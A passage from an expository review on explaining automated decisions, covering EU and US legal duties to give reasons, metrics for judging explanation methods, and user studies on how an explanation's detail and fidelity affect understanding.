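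The ruling also sets a minimum for what a company must explain. The explanation must enable people to understand which of their personal data the company used in the decision, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

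That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, but a single counterfactual might not be enough. If the lender tells the rejected woman only that it would have approved her had her debt been low, she doesn't learn that it also used her income and employment history.

The words "actually applied" also require accuracy. The information that CK received indicated very good credit, although the agency's assessment had kept her from getting a €10 contract. The Viennese court warned that the right would be useless if companies could provide incorrect information. The EU Court of Justice answered that the agency had to explain how it had reached the actual result, as well as any difference between that result and the one it had given CK.

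But the judges did not adopt the expert's list or require the agency to give CK everything she would need to test the explanation herself. If a company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance.

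The result resembles a layered explanation, in which the applicant gets a concise version and an official can examine fuller evidence. But this procedure starts only when a company claims that some information is protected, so many applicants may receive explanations that nobody outside the company has checked.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The right that CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including assessments of creditworthiness. A person affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the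 person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear", which means intelligible, but "main elements" allows the explainer to leave things out. The article does not specify how many elements to include or how accurate the explanation must be, although an explanation that named the wrong elements would hardly be meaningful. Some of the required information is about how people use the model's output rather than how the model produced it. A loan officer who follows every score would have to describe its role differently from one who treats it as a minor factor, even if the model had calculated the score in the same way.

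Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for the high-risk systems in the annex until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system falls under Article 86 before that date.

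Lenders that already use a credit model could also argue that Article 86 does not apply to them as long as they keep that model largely unchanged. On a literal reading, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A court could reject both arguments. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

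### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot simply tell them that they failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, there is no fixed number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

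The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. In a letter to the rejected woman, it could list "income" and "debt" without telling her that fixing either one would be enough for approval.

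Lenders also have some choice over which reasons count as principal. Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or with the average for all applicants. In an invented example, a rejected applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for employment. Applicants who only just passed average 35 and 40, so she is 15 points short on income and 10 on employment, and income comes first. All applicants average 38 and 55, so by that comparison she is 18 points short on income and 25 on employment, and employment comes first. In a system with many factors, this choice could determine which reasons appear in an applicant's letter.

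In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and can't use a model's opacity as an excuse. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on the circular should check its current status. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies whatever the circular's status.

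### When a reason can't be both short and accurate

Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of a combination of thirty features, none decisive alone. A list of all thirty would be hard for the applicant to use, but a letter that named four might lead them to think that changing those four would be enough.

Under Regulation B, the lender can leave out minor factors but not principal ones. The advice about four reasons is about what is likely to help applicants, and does not permit the lender to omit a fifth principal reason. If an accurate reason is puzzling, the lender still has to give it to the applicant.

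The EU Court of Justice requires explanations to be both concise and true to the procedure, without ranking one above the other. A company that can't describe its decision both briefly and accurately has not met its duty, and the model's complexity is no excuse. This gives companies a reason to follow Rudin's advice and use readable models. But the Court did not require such models, and it accepts a simple account of the criteria behind a decision instead of the full algorithm.

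Neither European nor American rules set a minimum fidelity score. A lender could not defend a refusal letter that gives false reasons by showing that its surrogate model is right about 95% of applicants, because each applicant is entitled to the reasons for her own refusal.

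## By what criteria should an explanation be judged?

The law does not require a score, but researchers who propose a new explanation method need some way to show that it improves on existing ones. Many offer little evidence. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed new methods. One in three relied entirely on anecdotes, and one in seven tested the method on users.

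Criteria for judging an explanation fall into three groups. Some compare the explanation with the target model, some assess it as scientists assess a theory, and some measure what people can do with it. These groups can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, partly because several criteria favour a particular amount of detail regardless of who the reader is.

### Deletion tests

Many explanations rank features by importance. To check a ranking, a tester can delete the features in that order and run the target model after each deletion. If the ranking is right, the output should change early. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the most important features first. Testers plot the output after each step and use the area under the curve as the score, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts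 the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

Suppose the lender with the two-out-of-three rule approves a man with sufficient income, low debt and short employment. The tester deletes features in ranked order by setting each to its unfavourable value, and counts approval as 1 and rejection as 0. If the explanation ranks income first, the outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, which average 0.25. If it wrongly ranks employment first, the first deletion changes nothing and the outputs are 1, 1, 0, 0, which average 0.5. The test correctly gives the better ranking the lower score.

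Deleting part of a photograph is harder, because the tester has to put something in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of filler can decide which explanation scores best, even for a model that anyone can read. Take a model whose output is 3a + b, and an input with a = 1 and b = 5. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 3 for a and by 5 for b, so if the test measures the size of the change, an explanation that ranks b first scores better. If the tester instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to the feature, the average change is 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so an explanation that ranks a first scores better. The paper proves that, for linear models, a zero filler favours methods that take the feature's value into account, and added noise favours methods that look only at the weights.

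They found the same instability in practice when they scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs, using a standard image classifier. The deletion test ranked the methods differently depending on the filler. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the classifier was trained on, so the score mostly reflected how the classifier handles unfamiliar images.

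A more realistic filler creates another problem. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, an image generator would fill the deleted areas with more snow, so deleting the most important feature would have no effect. Picard and colleagues found that the usual fillers either leave information in the image or make it look abnormal to the classifier. They propose computing a separate filler image for each classifier that gives its last layer almost no information. This filler did better on both counts.

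Poor explanations can also score well. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM beat leading methods on existing scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion scores measure only how the output responds to changes in the input. A high insertion score shows that the selected pixels are enough to produce the output in that particular sequence of images, but not that the network normally reaches its output by the same internal route.

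### How deletion tests treat longer explanations

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines two related scores that use a fixed set of top features. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the prediction when the tester removes these features, and *sufficiency* is the fall when the tester keeps only them. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

For the man whom the lender approved, an explanation that names only income passes the first test, because he would lose the approval without his income. It fails the second, because income alone is not enough for approval. An explanation that names income and debt passes both tests. One that names all three criteria also passes both, even though his employment had nothing to do with the approval, because neither test penalises irrelevant criteria.

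*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in language models. Explanation methods differ in how much of the text they keep during a test, so the usual scores can penalise a method for how much it removes as well as for which words it chooses. The paper proposes adjusting for the expected loss of information. The adjusted curves also show whether a method finds a small set of words that is enough for the output or a broad set that covers most of the evidence, a difference that a single average would hide.

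Some tests are too easy for the methods they are meant to check. One test requires a method's importance scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that any method designed to satisfy this rule, such as SHAP, passes trivially.

### Overlap with a known answer

A tester who already knows which features matter can compare them with the features the explanation names, without deleting anything. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several measures of this overlap. *Precision* is the share of the named features that matter, and *recall* is the share of the features that matter that the explanation names. *Intersection over union* divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

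Suppose the right answer has four features. An explanation that lists only two of them has 100% precision and 50% recall. One that lists all four plus four irrelevant ones has 50% precision and 100% recall. Intersection over union is 50% for both, so leaving out half the answer gets the same score as adding an equal number of irrelevant features to the full answer. An applicant checking one decision and an auditor looking for discrimination would probably prefer different explanations.

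The larger difficulty is finding the right answer to compare an explanation with. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses the features that influence the model's prediction as the right answer, rather than the true relationship in the world. Researchers rarely know those features for real data, so they invent data in which they can change one feature without changing the others. Baer and colleagues note that even then, a model with high accuracy on the invented data may not be using the features its designers intended.

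Evaluators of explanations for linear models often treat the model's weights as the correct explanation. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* objects that this gives every input the same correct explanation, and that the usual overlap measures compare only the order and sign of the weights. An explanation that says the first of two features matters slightly more than the second gets a perfect score for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, but also for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, where it is badly misleading.

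AXE, the alternative in that paper, does not require a known correct explanation. For each case, it finds the real cases most similar on the features the explanation names and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for the original case. On one network that predicts diabetes, SHAP scored 1.0, LIME 0.6 and a simple gradient method 0.4. Because AXE uses only real cases, it avoids the problem of strange inputs. But a feature can predict an output without causing it, as race did in Zerilli's example, so an explanation can name the wrong feature and still score well on AXE.

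### Agreement of outputs

A surrogate's average agreement with the target model can hide where the errors fall, as it did with the lender's 95% surrogate. High agreement also gives little protection against deliberate deception. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021) produced surrogates that matched unfair models in more than 80% of cases while appearing less than half as unfair.

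When testers measure agreement on artificial inputs near the case at hand, the score can also favour one method by design. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* points out that LIME chooses the explanation with the smallest squared error on such inputs, so its explanation must score best if a tester draws the inputs in the same way and scores by squared error. Another way of drawing the inputs gives SHAP the best score. The paper also tested two scores of this general type on models built to deceive LIME and SHAP, and the scores failed to identify the faithful explanation in 10 of 20 comparisons.

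Agreement may be more useful as a description of the target model. Eshbaugh measures how much of a network's behaviour a linear formula can reproduce. A high score means the network behaves almost like a linear formula, which is worth knowing even if the formula misses whatever makes the network more accurate.

### How many features a decision needs

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose measuring an explanation's level of detail by its *effective complexity*. The tester holds the most important features at their actual values, lets the others vary, and measures the expected error in the prediction. The effective complexity is the smallest number of features that must be held fixed to keep this error below a chosen tolerance.

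For the man the lender approved, holding income and debt fixed guarantees approval, whatever his employment. Holding only income fixed leaves the 600 applicants with sufficient income, of whom the lender rejects 100, so the error is about 17%. The effective complexity is therefore two with a tolerance of 5% and one with a tolerance of 20%.

So someone has to choose the tolerance before the score can be used to decide how detailed an explanation should be. The score does make that choice visible, unlike LIME's cap of K features. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez want to use their scores to shortlist explanations, so that researchers test fewer of them on users. They don't present the scores as a replacement for those tests.

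They also found that the desirable qualities of an explanation can conflict. They explained a network that reads handwritten digits by showing six typical examples of each digit. One method chose examples that the network nearly always classified as expected, but the examples were rather alike. Another chose more varied examples that matched the network's classifications less well, and these suggested that the network might confuse a 7 with a 2. A developer looking for faults might prefer the second set.

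### The explanation as a theory

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their criteria from the philosophy of science. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework is for mechanistic interpretability, where researchers often have two competing accounts of the same network and need reasons to prefer one.

An explanation must first be valid, which means that it names real parts, traces a causal chain, makes testable predictions, and is about the network itself rather than, say, the procedure for sampling its answers. A record of every calculation the network performs meets all four conditions, just as Erasmus and colleagues counted the full list of weights as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such a record valid but not good, because it compresses nothing and treats each input separately.

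To separate good explanations from merely valid ones, they use *virtues*, properties that they consider signs of truth. They collect these from four traditions:

- The Bayesian virtues concern probability. An accurate explanation makes the observed data likely, and a precise one makes risky predictions. A good explanation should also fit background knowledge and account for several observations together.
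- From Thomas Kuhn they take consistency, simplicity and *fruitfulness*, which is success on data that nobody had when the explanation was written. Kuhn's list also includes accuracy and breadth.
- From Karl Popper and David Deutsch they take falsifiability and being *hard to vary*. An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can adjust it to fit awkward results without making it worse.
- From Carl Hempel they take the use of general laws.

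Most of these criteria have a formula. For example, *co-explanation* compares the joint probability of the observations with the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that, according to an explanation, one component handles two tasks, so the network is equally likely to get both right or both wrong. The probability of two right answers is then 0.5, compared with 0.25 if the tasks were independent. This is twice as likely, which counts as one bit.

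They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They think the length of the description, or of the shortest program that produces it, is a better measure of simplicity than the number of parts.

Their main example concerns *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a network's internal activity into features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers usually count the active features. But picking one feature from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one from a list of a million takes about 20, so the count leaves out the extra bits a longer list requires. In earlier work by Ayonrinde and colleagues, using description length, which is measured in bits, gave a principled way to choose the size of the list and stopped the tool from splitting features needlessly.

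### A price for each extra detail

The formula for being hard to vary goes further than the others towards fixing a level of detail:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if explanation E is true, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase hv. LIME's formula also weighs accuracy against complexity, but has no common unit for the two. In hv, both terms are in bits if k is a length in bits and the logarithm has base 2. Adding a detail that takes 10 bits to state then lowers hv unless it makes the data at least 1,024 times as probable.

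In the lender example, suppose the explanation is the 95% surrogate, with the added statement that it is right 95% of the time. The base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the lender's 1,000 decisions is about −286. The full rule predicts every decision with certainty, so its logarithm is 0. The full rule is therefore worth having if it takes fewer than 286 extra bits to write down, or about 36 characters of ordinary text. With only 20 applicants and one mismatch, the limit would be less than 6 bits, which is under one character.

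So the formula does give an answer, which depends on how much data the researcher has. That makes sense for a scientist who worries about reading too much into a few observations, but less sense for the rejected woman who could get a loan by lowering her debt, because she needs to know this whether the lender has 20 applicants or 1,000.

### What the framework finds in current methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four approaches. Clustering, which sorts inputs into groups and describes the network's behaviour on a typical member of each, makes testable predictions but gives no causal chain. Sparse autoencoders do reasonably well on accuracy and simplicity, but their explanations may be easy to vary because researchers can add features or allow more of them to be active without much justification.

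Explanations that isolate a circuit do well on causal structure. Researchers judge a circuit partly by *completeness* (removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full network should have similar effects) and *minimality* (the circuit should contain nothing it doesn't need). These aims conflict with each other and with matching the network's behaviour, so a circuit cannot always meet all three. Researchers also tend to study each circuit alone, without asking whether the network reuses the circuit's parts elsewhere.

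The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues do best by these criteria, since a shorter proof and a tighter guarantee correspond directly to simplicity and accuracy. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that the field pays too little attention to simplicity, general laws and explaining several things at once. They compare listing all of a network's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

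The ratings are the two authors' judgements, based on a three-grade rubric, and another assessor might grade differently. The authors also call the right measure of simplicity an open question, and allow researchers with different purposes to weight the virtues differently. That may not matter much when choosing between two accounts of the same circuit, but it makes the right amount of detail depend on the researcher's purpose, although the framework started from truth alone.

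### Three levels of testing with people

A third approach is to find out whether the explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests into three levels:

1. *Application-grounded* tests use real experts on a real task or part of one. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation. This is the most direct evidence and the most expensive.
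2. *Human-grounded* tests use simpler tasks, often with laypeople. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and have to say what would change it. Testers can also simply ask which of two explanations is better.
3. *Functionally grounded* tests involve no people. The researcher uses a measurable stand-in, or proxy, such as the number of features or the depth of a tree.

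All scores that compare an explanation with the model belong to the third level. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such tests when earlier work with people has validated the proxy, when a method is too new for a user study, or when a study would be unethical. Producing shorter explanations shows that a new method is better only if someone has established that shorter ones help. Researchers can't assume that higher fidelity helps either, since Baer and colleagues found that some gains in correctness did not improve people's understanding.

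Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest why a single length limit is unlikely to suit every task. A nurse at a bedside may have only seconds to look at a model's output, while a scientist may spend hours on it. Experts can also group details into larger units. A doctor can read a list of several illnesses as "neurological disorder", so the same explanation contains fewer units for the doctor than for a patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these ideas as hypotheses for later testing and report no experiments of their own.

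### The value of an explanation for a decision

People rarely want to predict a model's output for its own sake, so *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) judges an explanation by how much it improves a decision. The researcher first has to specify the possible actions, the unknown facts, and the payoff for each combination. In the paper's medical example, a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy is worth 0.5 either way. A doctor should then order a biopsy when the probability of disease is above 50%.

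Their benchmark is an ideal reader who knows exactly how all the available information relates to the truth and always picks the best action. They use it to define three quantities. The *theoretic value* is how much better the ideal reader does with the information about each case than with only the overall frequencies. The *human-complementary value* is the part of the available improvement that people's unaided decisions don't already capture. The *behavioural value* is how much people's results change when they receive the explanation.

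Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reader, who has the input and the model's prediction and can use them perfectly, gains nothing from an explanation. Software computes the explanation from those two things, so it adds no information to them. Anyone who offers an explanation therefore assumes that its readers fall short of this ideal, and the case for any particular explanation depends partly on how far, and in what way, they do.

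They applied these ideas to two earlier studies. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. Without explanations they did poorly, achieving only about a fifth of the available improvement. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain no information about the AI's reasons, which suggests that much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanations.

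In the second study, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of the four types of explanation changed average accuracy by more than 2 points. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that wasn't already in people's own decisions. They concluded that a pilot without explanations would have revealed this in advance.

They also varied the amount of detail directly. The task was to work out whether a language model had learned from toxic comments, using a list of its one to five most important internal features. The ideal reader's results improved up to three features and then levelled off. A second language model, standing in for human readers, gained nothing from one or two features, 2 points from three, 3 from four and 4 from five, so it benefited from details that were redundant for the ideal reader. People might respond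 differently, but the result is a reason not to stop adding detail as soon as an explanation contains enough information in principle.

### When the ideal reader and real readers disagree

The opposite can also happen. In an invented example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a human reviewer can override it. The reviewer sees only the AI's recommendation and an explanation, never overrides a correct recommendation, and always makes the right decision after catching an error.

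A short explanation exposes 10 of the 20 errors, and reviewers catch all 10. A detailed one exposes all 20 but is hard to read, and reviewers catch only 6.

| | Errors exposed | Errors caught | Right decisions, real reviewers | Right decisions, ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Detailed explanation | 20 | 6 | 86 | 100 |

Real reviewers do better with the short explanation, although an ideal reader would choose the detailed one, which would also score higher for completeness. The hospital or bank that employs these reviewers should give them the short version, at least for now. If training or a clearer layout raised the share they catch above 50%, the detailed version would become the better choice.

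The result also depends on treating all errors as equal. Suppose each of the 10 errors that the short explanation hides does five times as much harm as each of the other 10, and that reviewers with the detailed explanation catch 30% of both kinds. With the short explanation, only the 10 harmful errors remain, and the total harm is 50. With the detailed one, 7 of each kind remain, and the total is 42. The detailed explanation is now better, although it still leads to fewer right decisions.

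### Which criteria already favour a level of detail

Most of these criteria have some preference about length built in, even when their users think of them as neutral measures of quality.

| Criterion | What determines the preferred amount of detail |
|---|---|
| Agreement of outputs | Nothing limits it, and a full copy of the model gets the top score |
| Sufficiency | Nothing limits it, unless the tester adjusts for the amount kept |
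| Overlap with a known answer | The size of the known answer |
| Effective complexity | The tolerance for error |
| Being hard to vary | The amount of data and the measure of complexity |
| Decision tests with real readers | The readers, their task and the payoffs |

Developers who select explanations only by how closely they match the model's output in effect set no limit on detail. Capping the number of features does set a limit, but usually without evidence about readers. Baer and colleagues point out that the common deletion scores mix correctness with compactness and completeness, so a high score may reflect an explanation's length as well as its correctness.

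Only the tests with people use results to set the amount of detail instead of fixing it in advance. Somebody still has to choose the task and the payoffs, so the problem of the lender who mainly wants fewer complaints remains. Even a payoff chosen honestly is not enough, because random highlights also improved people's decisions in the hotel review test. To find out whether readers have learned anything about the model, a tester also has to check the explanation against the model.

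## What do experiments show about detail, fidelity and understanding?

In most experiments, researchers change either an explanation's complexity (how much it contains) or its fidelity (how closely it matches the model), then test what people can do with it. The work on complexity is older and larger than the work on fidelity, and it began with a small study that tried to change both at once.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

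Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, separated an explanation's soundness from its completeness. Soundness is how truthfully each part describes the system, so it is close to fidelity. They built a program that recommended songs to 17 people with no background in computer science. The program chose artists by finding 15 listeners with similar taste among about 200,000 users of a music website. It then chose songs by combining 100 decision trees that used features such as tempo and loudness.

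The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100, and the least sound showed a tree with only one question. To vary completeness, the researchers added or removed other information, such as an overview of the whole process and the number of similar listeners shown. Each participant received one of four versions:

- high soundness and high completeness
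- medium soundness and medium completeness
- high soundness and low completeness
- low soundness and high completeness

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had picked it. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. Most people who received the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that version to do best. Three of the four highest scores, including the top score, 8.4, came from people who received the fullest and most truthful version.

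Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the program used, compared with 4.3 for the others, and they made fewer wrong guesses. Participants who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the rest. Those who saw the real trees but had little other information scored among the worst.

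Oversimplifying also had a drawback. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw the one-question tree. One of them couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanation and energy never did. This person was right to be suspicious, because the program used many features.

Each version had only four or five participants, so one unusual person could change the pattern. The study also can't separate the effects of soundness and complexity, because the researchers made explanations less sound by simplifying them. People may have struggled with the real trees because there was more to read.

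### Longer rules take longer to use

Later researchers tested complexity alone. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien under various conditions, then checked whether a recommendation followed from those rules. The rules concerned an alien so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

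Narayanan and colleagues varied the number of rules in an explanation, the number of items in each rule, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of new concepts. For example, they could define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and use "windy" in later rules, or write out the longer phrase each time. Almost every addition slowed people down, but extra rules and new concepts did so much more than repeated conditions.

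*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended this work, with several of the same researchers. Besides checking recommendations, participants also had to predict them and say whether changing one condition would alter the answer. The team recruited 900 people online but analysed results from only 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

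Among people who answered correctly, each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each new concept added about six. New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both foods and medicines, while extra lines had one for only one of the two. Repeating conditions had no significant effect on time.

People took about 8 to 13 seconds longer with a named concept than with the full phrase written into the rules, although Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time. A reader who sees "windy" has to find its definition and then return to the rule. The version with fewer but longer lines was therefore faster to use.

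People were mostly more satisfied with explanations they could use faster. They rated explanations as harder to use when they had more lines, more items per line or more concepts. People who worked faster also earned more per hour, which may have influenced these ratings.

However, none of the changes to the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably took whatever extra time they needed. A nurse with only a few seconds could not do that, and a longer explanation might then lead to more mistakes. The experiment also provides little evidence about people who find such rules difficult, since most of them would have failed the practice questions.

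People made more mistakes when deciding whether a change would alter the answer than when predicting a recommendation. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change is asking the first, harder kind of question.

### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used a more familiar task, in which 3,800 people across four experiments estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a linear formula that used either two features or all eight available. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions.

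The researchers chose apartments for which the two formulas gave the same rounded prediction, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. The visible formula was the model itself, so both the long and short explanations had perfect fidelity.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

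The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't. The researchers found the same result when they lowered the prices to match the rest of the United States.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between those who could see the formula and those who couldn't almost disappeared. Both results are consistent with information overload.

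The finding about mistakes concerns whether people saw a formula, and does not show that eight features are worse than two. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, the group that saw the eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

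These results suggest that it isn't enough to test whether a loan officer can predict a credit model's scores. An officer might learn to predict them very well and still miss an application that the model has scored wrongly.

### The form of an explanation and the words in it

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared decision trees with lists of weights, both used as surrogates for a small neural network. The 340 participants predicted how the network would classify mushrooms or wines, which the researchers labelled only as Type 1 and Type 2. The simpler explanations were a tree two questions deep or a list of three weights. The more complex ones were a tree three questions deep or a list of six weights. Every explanation, simple or complex, agreed with the network in 90% of the cases participants saw.

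Complexity had no significant effect, so the researchers left it out of the rest of their analysis. This result doesn't rule out an effect, because the step from two questions to three is small, some groups may have had only about 20 people, and the researchers did not publish an estimate of the effect.

The form of the explanation mattered more. With the explanation on screen, people who had the tree predicted 78.7% of the mushroom classifications correctly, compared with 65.6% for people who had the weights. For wine, people working from memory predicted 72.3% correctly with the weights and 63.9% with the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the weights did better here partly because wine quality depends more linearly on the wine's features.

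Participants also had to change one feature of a wine or mushroom so that the network would classify it differently. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with the weights but only 26.8% with the tree. A computer simulation of participants' reasoning suggests one reason is that moving a wine just past a threshold in the tree often failed to change the network's decision, because the network's boundary was in a different place. The trees matched 90% of the network's decisions but, like the lender's 95% surrogate, were poor guides to changing one.

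The words in an explanation may matter as well as its length. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers who might leave a phone company and one that used medical measurements to identify smokers. The researchers then trained one model on the five most informative features and another on five that were both informative and easy to understand. For the medical data, the second model used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine.

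The change had almost no effect on the models' accuracy. When 60 people compared pairs of explanations, they said they better understood the version with familiar features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone company data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. When another 59 people rated explanations one at a time, their ratings did not differ significantly between the versions.

These explanations always used five features, so people's preference had nothing to do with length. The preference fits the child welfare study's conclusion that the meaning of the factors may matter more than the model's simplicity. But Rossberg and colleagues asked only which explanation people felt they understood, and did not test whether anyone could predict a decision better. An earlier proof of concept by the same team, *Improving Explanations* (2026), did not test the explanations on users.

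### Four levels of correctness

Baer and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether fidelity helps people understand. They created the data and the classifier themselves, so they knew the correct explanation for every case and could control how wrong the explanations were.

Each of the 200 participants saw a series of jagged curves, each made of 200 points. Somewhere in each curve, the researchers had added either a peak or a valley 30 points wide. A peak put the curve in Class A, and a valley put it in Class B. The rest of the curve rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so people could not easily spot the added peak or valley.

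A coloured band over the curve was meant to show which part the supposed AI had used. For one group, the band was in exactly the right place. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region. At 70%, the band missed about 9 of the 30 important points and covered 9 irrelevant ones. Its size and colour were the same in every group, so people could not use them to judge its accuracy.

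Participants predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the right answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. In this task, called forward simulation, someone who guesses will be right about half the time. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness | People | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern | Named no pattern |
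|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. Between 70% and 55% it fell by only .019, and the researchers ruled out a fall of .10, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions. They concluded that there may be a threshold between 100% and 70% below which making an explanation less correct does not reduce accuracy further.

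The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks because people in the 70% group were already close to guessing, with an average only .044 above chance. A further drop of .10 would have put them below chance. Understanding might decline steadily as correctness falls and then level off near chance. Four levels of correctness are too few to distinguish this pattern from a sudden drop.

On either reading, an explanation that scored 70% was almost useless, even though it pointed mostly to the right place. A developer who saw that score might have expected the explanation to give people most of the benefit of a perfect one.

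### The step from 100% to 85%

The comparison between 100% and 85% fidelity matters most to developers, who often have to decide whether a small improvement is worth the effort. The result was inconclusive. Average accuracy was .066 lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017, so the true effect could be about three extra mistakes in 20 predictions, or none.

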